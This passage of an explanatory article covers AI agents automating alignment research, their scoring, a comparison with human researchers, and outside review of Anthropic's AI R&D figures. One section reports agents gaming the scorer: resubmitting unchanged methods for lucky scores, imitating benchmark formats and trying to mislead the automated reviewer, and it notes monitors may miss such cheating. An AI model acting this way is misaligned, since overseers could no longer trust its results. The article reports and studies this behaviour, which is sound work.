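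Three to five benchmarks determined the score for each failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is zero. A method therefore can't make up for making no progress on one benchmark by doing well on the others.

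The researchers also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They kept one benchmark secret from the agents and tested the winning methods with Petri, a tool that audits a model's behaviour in simulated conversations. For all ten failures, the top method improved the model on the secret benchmark. The audited methods also improved the model's behaviour in almost every case. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

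About 74 percent of the methods trained the model on text it had generated itself, and the rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model. So a model can generate much of its own training material while people supply the standard, in this case by choosing the failures, benchmarks and rules.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method for one of seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

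However, the people had to submit their ideas without testing and revising them, while the agents could learn from every result. The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. The researchers therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can produce many promising methods, which people can then refine.

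In another comparison, agents that began with a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had first read the same research literature. The comparison also tested only ideas about how to reach a goal, since people had chosen the goal in both cases.

### When the agents tried to satisfy the scorer

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve each method. Some attempts fell into more than one of these categories.

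Resubmission was the only form of cheating that worked, and only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its failure. The researchers excluded all the cheating attempts. The monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so they might miss kinds of cheating that the model doesn't recognise. The researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that pursued reward more strongly might tamper with the scoring.

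Another experiment tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only some of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. It used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the comparison covers only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix.

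Failures that no benchmark measures are harder to handle, because an agent has no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on such problems could produce convincing safety assessments with errors that neither people nor agents detect. Developers would then be confident in a system they had failed to align. This could happen even if no agent tried to sabotage the work, so catching dishonest agents wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

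### How much AI research AI does

Developers also use models for their ordinary research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. By May 2026, Claude was reportedly writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its software, but Chen and colleagues note that choosing research directions remained a bottleneck.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. It uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of the measured work reached full autonomy.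 According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, full autonomy would require the AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads, based on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. A model that overestimates its contribution could inflate the figure, although a consistent bias would distort the change over time less than the figure itself.

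Even if the figure is accurate, leading a task doesn't mean choosing its purpose, because a task at this level still begins with someone's prompt. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration*, a post from the same month, that people still set its research priorities.

People also stay involved after the work begins. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* cites an Anthropic study in which agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. But AI now does much of the checking. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review, and only about 50 of the most serious cases go to a person.

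### What outsiders can check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. METR concluded in its November 2026 report that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the benchmark estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR found that researchers mainly used AI as an assistant, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon become more important.

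Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed doesn't translate directly into the company's. The benchmark estimate may exaggerate the real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check.

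METR's review was independent, but readers can't verify much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

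Most of the other figures come from the developers. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. A developer that had tried a fully closed loop could keep a success or a failure secret. The loops that developers have described all depend on standards or supervision from people. This doesn't prove that a closed loop would fail, because developers may have chosen these arrangements for being cheaper, safer or easier to measure.
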